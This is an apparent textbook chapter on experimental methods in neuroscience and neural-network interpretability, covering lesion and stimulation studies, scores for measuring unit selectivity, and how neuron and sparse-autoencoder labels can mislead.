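A saccade is a quick jump of the eyes from one point to another. The frontal eye field, in the frontal cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that produce saccades, and electrically stimulating either one can trigger them. Schiller, True and Conway (1979), in *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, found that monkeys had only subtle deficits when either pathway was disrupted alone, but lost control of their saccades when both were. Someone who had removed only one structure might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

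*The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes monkeys that picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. After losing both structures, they could no longer direct their eyes to the pieces, but they kept removing and eating them. They therefore still had their appetite and the use of their hands.

*Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) describes an experiment in which researchers temporarily silenced the superior colliculus and then stimulated the frontal eye field. If the two pathways were independent, the stimulation should have triggered saccades as usual, but it did so in only about half the cases, and the eyes landed in abnormally variable places. This result complicates the obvious explanation that the two structures work like units A and B under the OR rule in our toy network, where either one is enough to keep the output on.

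Bell and Bultitude interpret the results to mean that one structure can replace the other, but only after the brain has had time to reorganise. The finch results suggest that suddenly silencing the colliculus may instead have disrupted the brainstem circuits it connects to. The experiment also tested saccades triggered by an electric current, which may depend on different things than a monkey's voluntary saccades. The double lesion therefore shows that each structure can eventually compensate for the loss of the other, but not that either would be enough from the start.

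Different systems can produce the same behaviour, which neuroscientists call degeneracy. The "backup heads" in language models are a partial counterpart. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, recount that researchers once hoped to use lesions to find the areas necessary for each task and brain imaging to find the sufficient ones. Because of degeneracy, the researchers had to accept that some behaviours may have no area that is both necessary and sufficient.

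People can do equally well on a task by using different strategies. Genon and colleagues give the example of remembering that two items go together. A person can store the pair as a single unit or store the two items separately, with a link between them, and the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus. Two people with equal scores on a memory test might therefore rely on different parts of the brain.

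### Stimulation that works only under some conditions

Activating direction-selective neurons in MT is not always enough to bias a monkey's judgement, although the first stimulation experiments might suggest that it is. As we have seen, stimulation mostly failed to do so in two monkeys at strongly depth-selective sites. DeAngelis and Newsome also found that the effect of stimulating a single site could depend on the depth of the dots on the screen, even though depth was irrelevant to the monkey's task.

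At one site, the neurons preferred dots slightly behind the plane the monkey was looking at. With the dots at that depth, the current biased the monkey's answers as much as making another 17% of the dots move in the preferred direction. With the dots well in front of the plane, the current had no effect. The bias returned at the same size when the researchers moved the dots back to the preferred depth, so it is unlikely that the effect had disappeared because the electrode had shifted or the cells had stopped responding. At another site, where the neurons had little depth selectivity, the current had a clear effect at all three depths the researchers tried. Across 65 sites, the effect of stimulation tended to depend more on depth where the neurons were more depth-selective, but the correlation was weak (0.37).

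In depth-selective tissue, the current could shift judgements of depth, so it did not simply work badly there. The two kinds of site may send their signals to different places, but DeAngelis and Newsome think it more likely that each monkey learned during training which neurons to rely on.

An experiment's result can also depend on how many neurons researchers activate or silence, and which ones. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* reports that activating most of the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, impairs memory in rodents, but activating only the 4% to 6% of its cells that were active when a memory formed makes the animal behave as if it were remembering. Silencing the whole dentate gyrus impairs memory formation but not recall, while silencing just the 6% to 9% of its cells that were active during learning impairs both. The review suggests that such differences depend on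 how many cells researchers silence, when, and for how long.

### Controls that could have exposed the errors

Removing two components together can reveal a role that stays hidden when only one is removed because the other compensates, but researchers also need to remove each one separately. Slonina and colleagues report that experiments aimed at the primary auditory cortex often also silence a neighbouring area, the dorsal zone. The large deficits in locating sounds that researchers have attributed to the primary cortex appear only when both areas are silent. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 100 components make 4,950 pairs, so researchers need other evidence about which components might share a role.

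Testing at several time scales helps separate an immediate disruption from a lasting loss. Jeurissen and colleagues found their effect by looking at the earliest trials, and Otchy and colleagues found theirs by following birds for days. The method of removal also matters. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice trained to tell tones apart recovered this ability within hours of an auditory cortex lesion, but not during optogenetic silencing over the same period.

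Rewards can also affect recovery. Slonina and colleagues point out that an animal rewarded for correct answers while a brain area is silenced can learn another way to do the task. Rewarding those trials at random makes such learning less likely, but an animal that notices the laser may then behave differently whenever it is on.

Recording from connected areas can show whether the damage has spread, as it did from Nif to HVC. It could also help identify what compensates for LIP, for instance by showing whether activity in the frontal eye field or in LIP on the other side changes as the bias fades. In a related approach, *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* measured choice probability from electrical signals in two visual areas, including MT, before and after silencing the local neurons, to separate signals that influence a decision from signals that only accompany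 it.

The size of a deficit can depend on the task. Animals without a working auditory cortex have great difficulty telling a rising tone from a falling one if both sweep through the same range of pitches. According to Slonina and colleagues, they have only mild difficulty if the ranges overlap partly, because they can then use the pitch at the start or end. A researcher who used only the easier task might conclude that the auditory cortex contributes little to detecting the direction of a sweep.

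Varying the task can also correct a description that is too narrow. Some LIP neurons respond selectively to the number of items in a picture, so researchers have called them number neurons. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* suggests that they may instead belong to a general system for distinguishing whatever the animal's current task requires, whether number, colour or the direction of moving dots. Tests that vary only number could not distinguish these possibilities.

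## Measuring selectivity: scores and test inputs

Researchers who measure a unit's selectivity choose a score to summarize its responses and a set of inputs to test it on. Either choice can make a poor detector look excellent.

Suppose Monarch butterflies appear in 1 of every 1,000 images. A unit fires at strength 1 on 90% of the images with a Monarch and on 1% of the others, and its activation is otherwise 0. In a million images, it would fire on 900 of the 1,000 with Monarchs and on 9,990 of the 999,000 without.

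### One unit, several scores

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, adapted a class selectivity index from neuroscience to study whether networks depend on their most selective units. They find the class of inputs with the highest mean activation, μ(class), and compare it with the mean over all other inputs, μ(others):

selectivity index = [μ(class) − μ(others)] / [μ(class) + μ(others)]

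If activations are never negative, the index runs from 0, for a unit with the same mean on every class, to 1, for a unit that is active on only one class. The Monarch unit scores (0.90 − 0.01) / (0.90 + 0.01), or about 0.98.

The index doesn't account for how common the class is or how much activations vary around the two means. It also depends on where zero lies. Adding 1 to all of the unit's activations would lower its index to 0.31, although the unit would separate the images exactly as well as before. Morcos and colleagues also point out that a unit with a little information about every class gets a low score.

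Precision and recall count firings instead of averaging activations. The unit's recall is 90%, but its precision is only 900 / 10,890, or about 8%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high, and here it is 0.15. A low F1 does not show whether the unit fires too often or too rarely. All three scores also need a threshold for what counts as firing, and they ignore how strongly the unit fires above it.

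The area under the ROC curve avoids choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of inputs without the concept on which the unit fires, as the threshold moves. The area under it has a simple meaning:

ROC area = P(activation on a random concept input > activation on a random other input)

The ROC area counts ties as half. It uses the calculation behind the "antineuron" in the monkey experiments, with activations in place of spike counts. The Monarch unit scores 0.945. Like the selectivity index, the ROC area does not depend on how rare the concept is.

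Researchers who study image networks often measure overlap, or intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = cases where the unit fires and the concept is present / cases where either is true

The Monarch unit's IoU is 0.08 when counted over whole images. Researchers more often count pixels, comparing the region where the unit is active with the region people have marked as containing the concept. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, did this for 512 units in a network trained to recognise scenes, setting each unit's threshold so that it was active on 0.5% of pixels. The best single concept for each unit had an average IoU of only 0.059. If precision and recall were equal, an IoU of 0.059 would put both at about 11%.

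Low overlap has several possible causes. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit can be active on only 0.5%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.1, however accurate the unit is. A unit's activation map is also coarser than the image, so some of the mismatch may come from imprecise object outlines. Sometimes the label is too narrow, as when the unit whose best single label was "bullring" responded to sports fields in general. Even so, the usual standard is lenient, since Network Dissection, the method that Mu and Andreas extended, counts a unit as a detector if its IoU exceeds 0.04.

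Correlation uses the full strength of the activations. If a is the unit's activation and c is 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent, then

correlation = mean of [(a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c)] / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of c)

The Monarch unit's correlation is 0.27. Correlation accounts for rarity, but like F1 it does not separate false firings from misses. It also measures only how well a straight line fits the relationship between activation and concept.

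### How a balanced test set hides false firings

Researchers often test on equal numbers of inputs with and without the concept. With 1,000 of each, the Monarch unit would fire on 900 images with Monarchs and 10 without, so its precision would appear to be 99%.

| Score | Monarchs in 1 of 1,000 images | Monarchs in half of the images |
|---|---|---|
| Class selectivity index | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| ROC area | 0.945 | 0.945 |
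| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| IoU (whole images) | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Correlation | 0.27 | 0.89 |

The unit behaves the same way in both tests. The first three scores don't change, because none of them depends on how common the concept is. The other four are low on the natural mix of images and high on the balanced mix, so even a good choice of score doesn't help if the test set is unrealistic.

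A balanced test is still useful for estimating recall, r, and the false-positive rate, f. If the concept makes up a share b of ordinary inputs, then

precision on ordinary inputs = r × b / [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

But for a rare concept, this requires a very accurate estimate of f, and therefore many inputs without the concept. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) evaluates classifiers that read SAE features, using balanced tests with up to 1,500 examples with the concept and 1,500 without it. In a test of that size, a unit with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.2% would fire on about three of the 1,500 negatives. Its precision on the test would be 99.8%, but if the concept occurred in 1 of 1,000 ordinary inputs, its precision on those inputs would be 31%.

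Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe a unit much like the imaginary one in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They recorded unit activations in AlexNet, an image classifier, for the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly. One unit had a selectivity index of 0.92, and 59 of the 60 images that activated it most were of Monarch butterflies. This is well above the threshold used by earlier researchers, who called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images shared a label.

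But the top 60 images included fewer than 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images, and the unit's activation was 0 on 72 Monarch images. Gale and colleagues also tried a looser threshold, chosen to maximise recall minus the false-positive rate, and report that more than 99% of the images above it were not Monarchs.

The selectivity index did not help much in finding better units. In one layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units that Gale and colleagues analysed had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had more than 90% of their top 60 images in one class. They accept that how selective a "detector" must be is partly a matter of terminology. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, the unit should fire on most inputs that contain the concept, and most of the inputs it fires on should contain the concept. None of the AlexNet units they studied came close, which is good evidence against calling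 them detectors of whole object classes. The units could still be good detectors of something that the class labels don't describe.

Scores also depend on which other concepts researchers consider. Knauer and Rodner's *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) studied a network that makes predictions from tables of data, here hospital records. For each neuron and diagnosis, they calculated how surprisingly strong the association was compared with other neurons' associations with that diagnosis. They then divided this value by the sum of the neuron's values for all the diagnoses. The highest selectivity was 0.73, which they call moderate. As they note, a smaller set of concepts tends to produce higher scores because the sum has fewer terms. The score also can't show whether a neuron responds to something outside the set.

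### Testing the scores themselves

A good score should be highest for the right label and lower for a label that is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked whether 18 scores behave this way. In their example, a unit that fires on pets is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Precision is perfect for the label "animal", since every picture the unit fires on shows an animal, and recall is perfect for "dog", since the unit fires on every dog. IoU is perfect only for "pet".

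They turned this idea into two tests. Both begin with the concept that best describes a unit and a list of the inputs that contain that concept.

1. In the missing-labels test, they delete a random half of the positive labels, which imitates a description that is too narrow.
2. In the extra-labels test, they add positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, which imitates a description that is too broad.

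The score should fall each time. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the share of units for which it fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. They used real units from vision and language models, and simulated units that matched a concept perfectly and fired on anywhere from half of the inputs to 1 in 10,000. To pass, a score had to fall in more than 90% of cases in every test. The table gives some results for real units.

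| Score | Fell with half the labels missing | Fell with twice as many labels | Passed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| ROC area | 52.8% | 99.99% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |

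(The paper swaps the names "precision" and "recall" and lists this ROC area as "inverse AUC", because it treats the label as a prediction of the unit's activity and not the other way round.)

Two other scores, the area under the precision-recall curve and cosine similarity, also passed. Cosine similarity resembles correlation but does not subtract the means. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation, cosine similarity became almost useless for picking out the right concept, while correlation did not change.

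Precision fails because adding labels cannot lower it, since every firing that was on the concept still counts as on the concept. Recall fails because it is about the same on a random half of the concept inputs as on all of them, so it is nearly as likely to rise as to fall.

The ROC area fails because most concepts are rare. Suppose a unit fires on exactly the right 1,000 images in a million, and half of those images then lose their labels. The unit's 500 firings on them now count as false positives, but they are a tiny share of the 999,500 negatives, so the ROC area falls only from 1 to 0.99975. Precision falls to one half, which lowers F1 to two thirds and IoU to one half.

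The class selectivity index was not among the 18 scores, but the same arithmetic shows that it would do badly. With half the labels missing, this perfect unit's index falls only to 0.999. With twice as many labels, the unit's mean activation on the labelled inputs falls to 0.5, but its mean on the other inputs is still 0, so the index stays at 1.

Real labeling mistakes may not be random, since a person who labels a dog unit "animal" has chosen a particular broader category. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on one image network with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words in a hierarchy, and got very similar results. They also checked whether each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones on units whose concept was already known, mostly output units, and correlation did best on average. They warn that hidden units may differ from output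 units, and that a reliable score must pass both tests, but passing them does not guarantee reliability.

### Why top-and-random samples fail

Calculating a correlation over a whole dataset requires a label for every input. To save money, some researchers take half of their sample from the inputs that activate the unit most and half at random. Correlation passes both tests on the full data, but it failed the extra-labels test when Oikarinen and colleagues sampled this way, with 25 inputs of each kind.

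Suppose a unit fires only on Monarchs, in 1 of 1,000 images, and its label fits twice as many images. The 25 top images all fit the label, so the test can expose the error only if the 25 random images include one that fits the label but on which the unit does not fire. About 1 in 1,000 images meets that condition, so the chance of drawing at least one is about 2.5%. In the simulation with units this rare, correlation fell in 2.7% of runs. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why the GPT-4 descriptions that Huang and colleagues examined scored well on an automatic check of this kind but much less well on F1.

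It is fine to oversample the strongest activations if the calculation corrects for it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, chose images with a higher probability if the unit was strongly active and an automatic image-text model thought the concept was present. They then weighted each image by

weight = probability under uniform sampling / probability under the sampling actually used

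An image that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts one tenth as much. This method was about as accurate as uniform sampling but used one thirtieth as many images. The weights can't correct for images that had no chance of being selected, so every image must have some chance.

### Choosing test inputs

Precision is fairly easy to measure because people only need to label images on which the unit fires, though they should sample from all of its firings and not just the strongest. Recall is harder because the missed examples are scattered among the many images on which the unit does not fire. The Monarch unit misses 100 butterflies among about 989,000 such images, so a random sample of 100 of these images would almost certainly contain none of the missed butterflies. It is usually easier to start with a collection of inputs known to contain the concept and count how many activate the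 unit.

The labels may be wrong. In the crowdsourcing study, workers made mistakes on about 13% of images. At that rate, if they labelled 1,000 images with one Monarch among them, they would wrongly mark about 130 others as Monarchs. Oikarinen and colleagues reduced the problem by combining two ratings per image with the image-text model's estimate, so their most accurate results depend partly on that model's estimates. Concepts can also be too rare to test properly. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), for example, none of the four images retrieved for birds with purple underparts showed such a bird. The paper suggests that there were too few examples for the autoencoder to learn a feature for the concept.

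Testing the full range of activation matters because a label can fit a unit's strongest responses but few of its weaker ones. The crowdsourcing study compared five ways of labelling units in two image networks. The labels with the highest average correlation, 0.19, came from a method designed to fit all activations. Two methods that use large language models to write detailed descriptions averaged about 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that these descriptions were too specific because they were based only on the strongest activations. Even 0.19 is low, probably in part because the workers made errors.

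The test inputs should also differ from those that suggested the label. Mu and Andreas had 1,105 concepts to choose from for each unit. With so many candidates, the best match on one set of images may be partly due to chance, and measuring the match again on new images would show how much.

Random negatives are often too easy. Most photographs look nothing like a Monarch, so a unit that responds to anything orange and black might rarely fire on them. Hard negatives, such as tiger lilies and other orange butterflies, would distinguish that unit from a Monarch detector. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) applies this idea to features that supposedly detect a kind of reasoning in text. Its negative passages use the words that had accompanied the feature's activity in ordinary content without the reasoning, while its positive passages express the reasoning without any of those words. A feature that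 responds only to the words should fire on the negatives but not on the positives.

Researchers can also collect hard negatives from a classifier's mistakes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gathers 50 inputs that a classifier wrongly labeled as containing a concept, then trains a second classifier to detect what they have in common. Comparing the two classifiers showed that classifiers trained on balanced data could be highly accurate while relying heavily on cues that tend to accompany the concept but are not part of it.

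A unit's false-positive rate is usually higher on hard negatives than on ordinary inputs. Researchers should therefore report the hard-negative rate separately, or weight the hard negatives by how often they occur before using that rate to estimate precision.

### Testing a label on generated images

Another source of new inputs is an image generator. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, use one to check labels for units in image classifiers. Their method has three stages:

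1. Select units whose strong responses stand out, by comparing the 99th percentile of a unit's activations with its median, and take the 20 images that activate each one most.
2. Crop these images to the region where the unit is active, group similar crops, and use an image-text model to find the two best-matching concepts for each group.
3. Generate new images from each concept's name and measure how often the unit responds strongly to them.

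"Strongly" means above a threshold T that the unit exceeds on only 1% of the original images:

activation rate = generated images with activation above T / all generated images

For one unit, the second stage produced two candidate labels, "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for the coat label and 0.26 for the beard label, so Ji and colleagues rejected the beard label, although it had seemed to fit the unit's top images.

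Across a layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the new method's labels had an average activation rate of 86.29%, against 57.91% for the best rival method. This comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because its final stage discards labels with below-average rates and then recalculates the average. Without that stage, the average was 72.87%, which is still clearly better than the rival's but cuts the lead by about half. Some of the remaining lead probably exists because the new method leaves out units without a clear preference.

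The activation rate is a form of recall, measured on generated images. It measures how often the unit fires when the concept is present, but not whether it also fires on other things. The imaginary Monarch unit might score about 90%, above the method's average, even though 92% of its firings on ordinary images are false. Recall also fails the missing-labels test, so a unit that responds to all dogs could have a high activation rate for "Dalmatian".

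Oikarinen and colleagues describe a related problem with using generated examples as positives and ordinary images as negatives. Some ordinary images will also contain the concept, so some negative labels will be wrong. They suggest measuring recall on generated inputs and precision on real, labelled inputs, then combining the two into an F1 score, as Huang and colleagues did for language models.

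Generated images may also differ from the images a network normally processes. Ji and colleagues tested a network trained on satellite photographs, which look very different from the generated images. The activation rate averaged 75.45%, compared with 84.40% for a similar network trained on ordinary scenes, and the rates for two competing methods also fell. A low rate might therefore mean that the label is wrong or that the generated images are unsuitable. A high rate could also be misleading if the unit responds to something the generated images have in common. Generating images from unrelated labels would test for this, since the unit should rarely activate on them.

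## Selective responses that were given the wrong label

A component can respond reliably to certain inputs and still get the wrong label, because the label is a guess about what those inputs have in common. People used to make these guesses by reading the inputs that activated a neuron most strongly, and language models now do much of this work. Both have produced labels that sound right but are wrong, and others that are true but uninformative.

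### One neuron, three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT, an early language model. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. For a given neuron in the last layer, they then looked at the ten sentences from a single collection that activated it most.

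The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about what various songs meant. The top sentences from one of the Wikipedia sets began with a date and described a historical event, and those from the novels described somebody taking an object out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one collection would have had a clear label and ten good examples to support it. The neurons showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

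Directions with randomly chosen weights looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was the top ten for a neuron or direction, or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, 82% of the sets from random directions and 14% of the randomly drawn sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its representation space. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction is unrelated to that topic. The four collections also occupy different regions of the space, so the furthest sentences along the same direction come from a different neighbourhood in each collection. The annotators added some error, since the one who found the most patterns per set found nearly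 three times as many as the one who found the fewest.

Some neurons did track something more general. The researchers sorted each collection's sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each group. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups for 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It did so in the same direction in all four collections for only about 1.6% of pairs. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most trends in one collection did not hold in the others.

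Later researchers have often used mixed text instead. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) draws its examples from the Pile, a large mixture of sources, and reports that each set of top examples came from at least two of those sources. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron responded most strongly to only one kind of text. Pooling sources can even hide the problem. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared a neuron's ten highest activations in two collections, the ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, a pooled top ten would have come entirely from one collection.

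### Labels that fit only the best examples

Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 XL neurons, all taken from the best-scoring 0.6% of about 300,000. Each score was based on only ten pieces of text, five that activated the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. The neurons often failed to fire on inputs that fitted their descriptions and often fired on inputs that did not. One neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired for Wednesday but not Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

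Among these 300 descriptions, the correlation between the score and F1 was −0.1, so a reader could not have used the score to pick out the reliable ones. We shouldn't expect a strong correlation, though, because all of them had scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

Some of the labels were too vague to test. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues point out that "mentions of pizza and related food items" might cover all Italian food or only the ingredients of a pizza. Researchers have to choose one meaning before they can count the label's errors.

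They also used the labels to choose groups of neurons for their intervention tests, in tasks such as changing the tense of a verb or naming a country's capital. Neurons chosen by their labels mostly had no more effect than randomly chosen ones, though labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons whose measured activations followed the concept had much larger effects. The network therefore contained groups of neurons that were both selective and influential, but GPT-4's labels were not a reliable way to find them.

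GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and methods for labelling components have changed since Huang and colleagues' study. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical newer check. One language model describes an SAE feature from up to 15 of the passages that activate it most strongly. Another then uses the description to guess which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of these do, at varying strengths, and the rest are random passages that don't. The guesses were about 90% accurate for ordinary SAEs. This check includes weaker activations, but a label that is too broad can still pass because the other passages are random, as the extra-labels test in the previous section showed.

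### Features that follow the words around reasoning

Language models that work through problems step by step often write "wait" or "let's break this down". Several groups have reported SAE features for reasoning because the features respond much more to such text than to other text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether features chosen this way respond to the reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it.

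They compared each feature's activations on worked solutions and on ordinary web text:

d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on other text) / pooled standard deviation

The researchers took the 100 features with the highest d in each of 14 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, and ran further combinations as a check. The average d of the chosen features ranged from 0.68 to 1.04, so these features did separate the two kinds of text.

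The researchers then found the words and short phrases that most activated each feature and inserted a few of them into ordinary text. This detectably raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features. That range includes rises as small as 0.2 standard deviations and uses whichever of several insertion methods worked best. If we count only rises of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range is 23% to 66%.

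For features that barely responded to inserted words, they used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. It guessed what the feature responded to, then wrote two kinds of text:

1. Passages with the suspected pattern but no reasoning. These counted against the feature if they activated it more than half as strongly as its best reasoning passage.
2. Rewrites of the feature's top reasoning passages that kept the meaning but changed the wording. These counted against the feature if its activation fell below 5% of that maximum.

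Gemini had up to ten rounds for each feature. None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature, and Gemini classified 236 of them with high confidence as responding to something else. Many responded to openings such as "I need to figure out" or formal phrases such as "We are given".

Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. SAEs typically pay a penalty for every activation they use. In a simplified version, the best activation for a direction in which the input has size x is

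max(|x| − λ/2, 0), with the sign of x

where λ sets the penalty. Suppose that λ/2 is 0.3 and that reasoning text always contains a cue of size 1 in a single direction. The SAE keeps 0.7 of it. Suppose the rest of the reasoning also has a total size of about 1, but varies from passage to passage and is spread over 100 directions. It then has a typical size of only 0.1 in each direction, which is well below 0.3, so the penalty removes nearly all of it. By the bound that Ma and colleagues prove, less than 0.3% of its squared size survives on average. The model assumes a fixed set of perpendicular directions, so it shows how a real SAE could come to favour cues, not that it must.

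The result of zero out of 248 is less decisive than it looks. A persistent search can probably find exceptions to almost any feature, and the main experiments did not apply the same search to a trusted feature, such as one for French text, so we don't know how often the procedure would reject a good feature. Gemini also proposed the explanations, wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts. The test with inserted words is better evidence because it needed no judgement from a language model, and it is enough to show that a large d is weak support for the label "reasoning".

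Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the features in one model. Accuracy on mathematics and science questions stayed the same or fell, in one case from 37.9% to 13.6%. This doesn't establish what the features detect, since disturbing a network can lower its accuracy for many reasons. The researchers also acknowledge that none of these tests rules out the possibility that the model represents reasoning across many features at once.

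### A hundred features for plural nouns

The same label can accurately describe many features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 SAE features from two language models, all labeled by human experts. The experts used only 235 different labels, and 82% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applied to 101 features at 18 different places in the two models.

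McCann measures how much a label leaves open about which feature it refers to. If n features share a label, someone who reads it still needs log₂(n) bits of information to identify the right one. Averaging over all N features gives

remaining uncertainty = sum over labels of (n/N) × log₂(n)

The remaining uncertainty was 2.85 bits, compared with the 9.5 bits needed to identify one feature among 722 without any label. This is equivalent to choosing among about seven equally likely features. About a third of the remaining uncertainty comes from "plural nouns" alone.

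These figures probably overstate the problem for SAE features in general, because the collection seems to concentrate on singulars and plurals, which account for 13 of the 15 most common labels. Some sharing of labels is also harmless, since two models can both have features for plural nouns, and a model may pass the same information from layer to layer. McCann notes that we can learn something about the model from such repetition.

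The experts' notes included details that the short labels left out. Among the features labelled "plural nouns", one was active in algebra, another in several languages, and another mainly on nouns that were the object of a preposition. If a researcher reports that a model uses "the plural-noun feature", the reader can't tell which feature the claim is about.

McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap even more, but did not test this. *SAEExplainer* (2026) provides some support by comparing labels for 2,000 features from a single layer of a Llama model, which avoids the harmless repetition between layers. Labels from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of features, tended to be broad even for features with very different directions. A labelling model trained with feedback from the features' activations wrote more specific labels for the same features, so some of the overlap must come from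 the labelling rather than the features.

### Good scores from random networks

If a labelling method finds meaningful features because a network has learned something, it should do much worse on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They fitted SAEs to the trained models and to versions with random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, so that the same word never produced the same input twice.

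The researchers automatically labelled 100 features per sparse autoencoder. They then gave a language model each label with passages in which some words were marked, and the model judged whether those words had activated the feature. In the largest model, the areas under the ROC curve for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control was close to chance. Among the smallest models, the random networks did worse relative to the trained ones.

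An SAE can probably find selective features in a random network because the network still receives real language. Each word enters as the same numbers every time, and enough of that pattern survives the random layers for an SAE to find it. In an untrained network, one feature responded to the word "trainers", whether it meant coaches, running shoes or medical training equipment. Its label began with nouns for "people who train others". Another feature, in a network with random weights, responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". Its label was a list of common nouns, proper nouns and adjectives "found in various contexts", which fits almost any text.

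The best reply is that these features are real, because some structure comes from the data, and that other measures do separate trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues provide much of the evidence for this themselves. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, which are words or pieces of words:

entropy = −sum over tokens of p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on a given token. The entropy is 0 if a feature responds to only one token, and 3 bits if it responds equally to eight. It rose from layer to layer in trained networks and generally stayed lower in random ones. Only the trained networks had features that were both spread across many tokens and well described by their labels. Heap and colleagues also cite two earlier studies that distinguished trained from random networks, one using label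 scores in a single-layer network and the other using chess games.

This reply is a convincing defence of SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may capture much more from networks that have been trained. But it doesn't justify relying on the label score, which failed to distinguish trained networks from random ones. Entropy can't replace the label score, because the noise control also had high entropy even though its features made no sense. A useful test therefore needs to combine the two measures. A feature that responds to "trainers" in a random network does detect that word, but its good score isn't evidence of something the network had learned.

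Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models, but fixed either the SAE's encoder or its decoder at random values and trained the rest of the SAE. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature contributes to the reconstruction. In a milder version, they let the decoder's directions move but kept their cosine similarity to the random starting directions at 0.8 or more. The table gives averages over three training runs for one type of SAE on the model Gemma-2-2B.

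| SAE | Share of variation reconstructed | Accuracy at recognising a concept from one feature | Score for editing one fact without changing others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Across all the models and layers Korznikov and colleagues tested, trained SAEs did significantly better than the random versions in 30 of 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 of 30 on recognising concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. They conclude that the random versions "match" trained SAEs, but their main comparison uses the best random version for each measure, and no single version in the table does about as well as trained SAEs on all three.

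The label scores, 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the one whose decoder stayed near its random start, need even more careful interpretation. A label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder, and the second SAE's encoder was free to learn. Its decoder could also learn a good deal, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction, whereas two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The random encoder is the fairest comparison for labels, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

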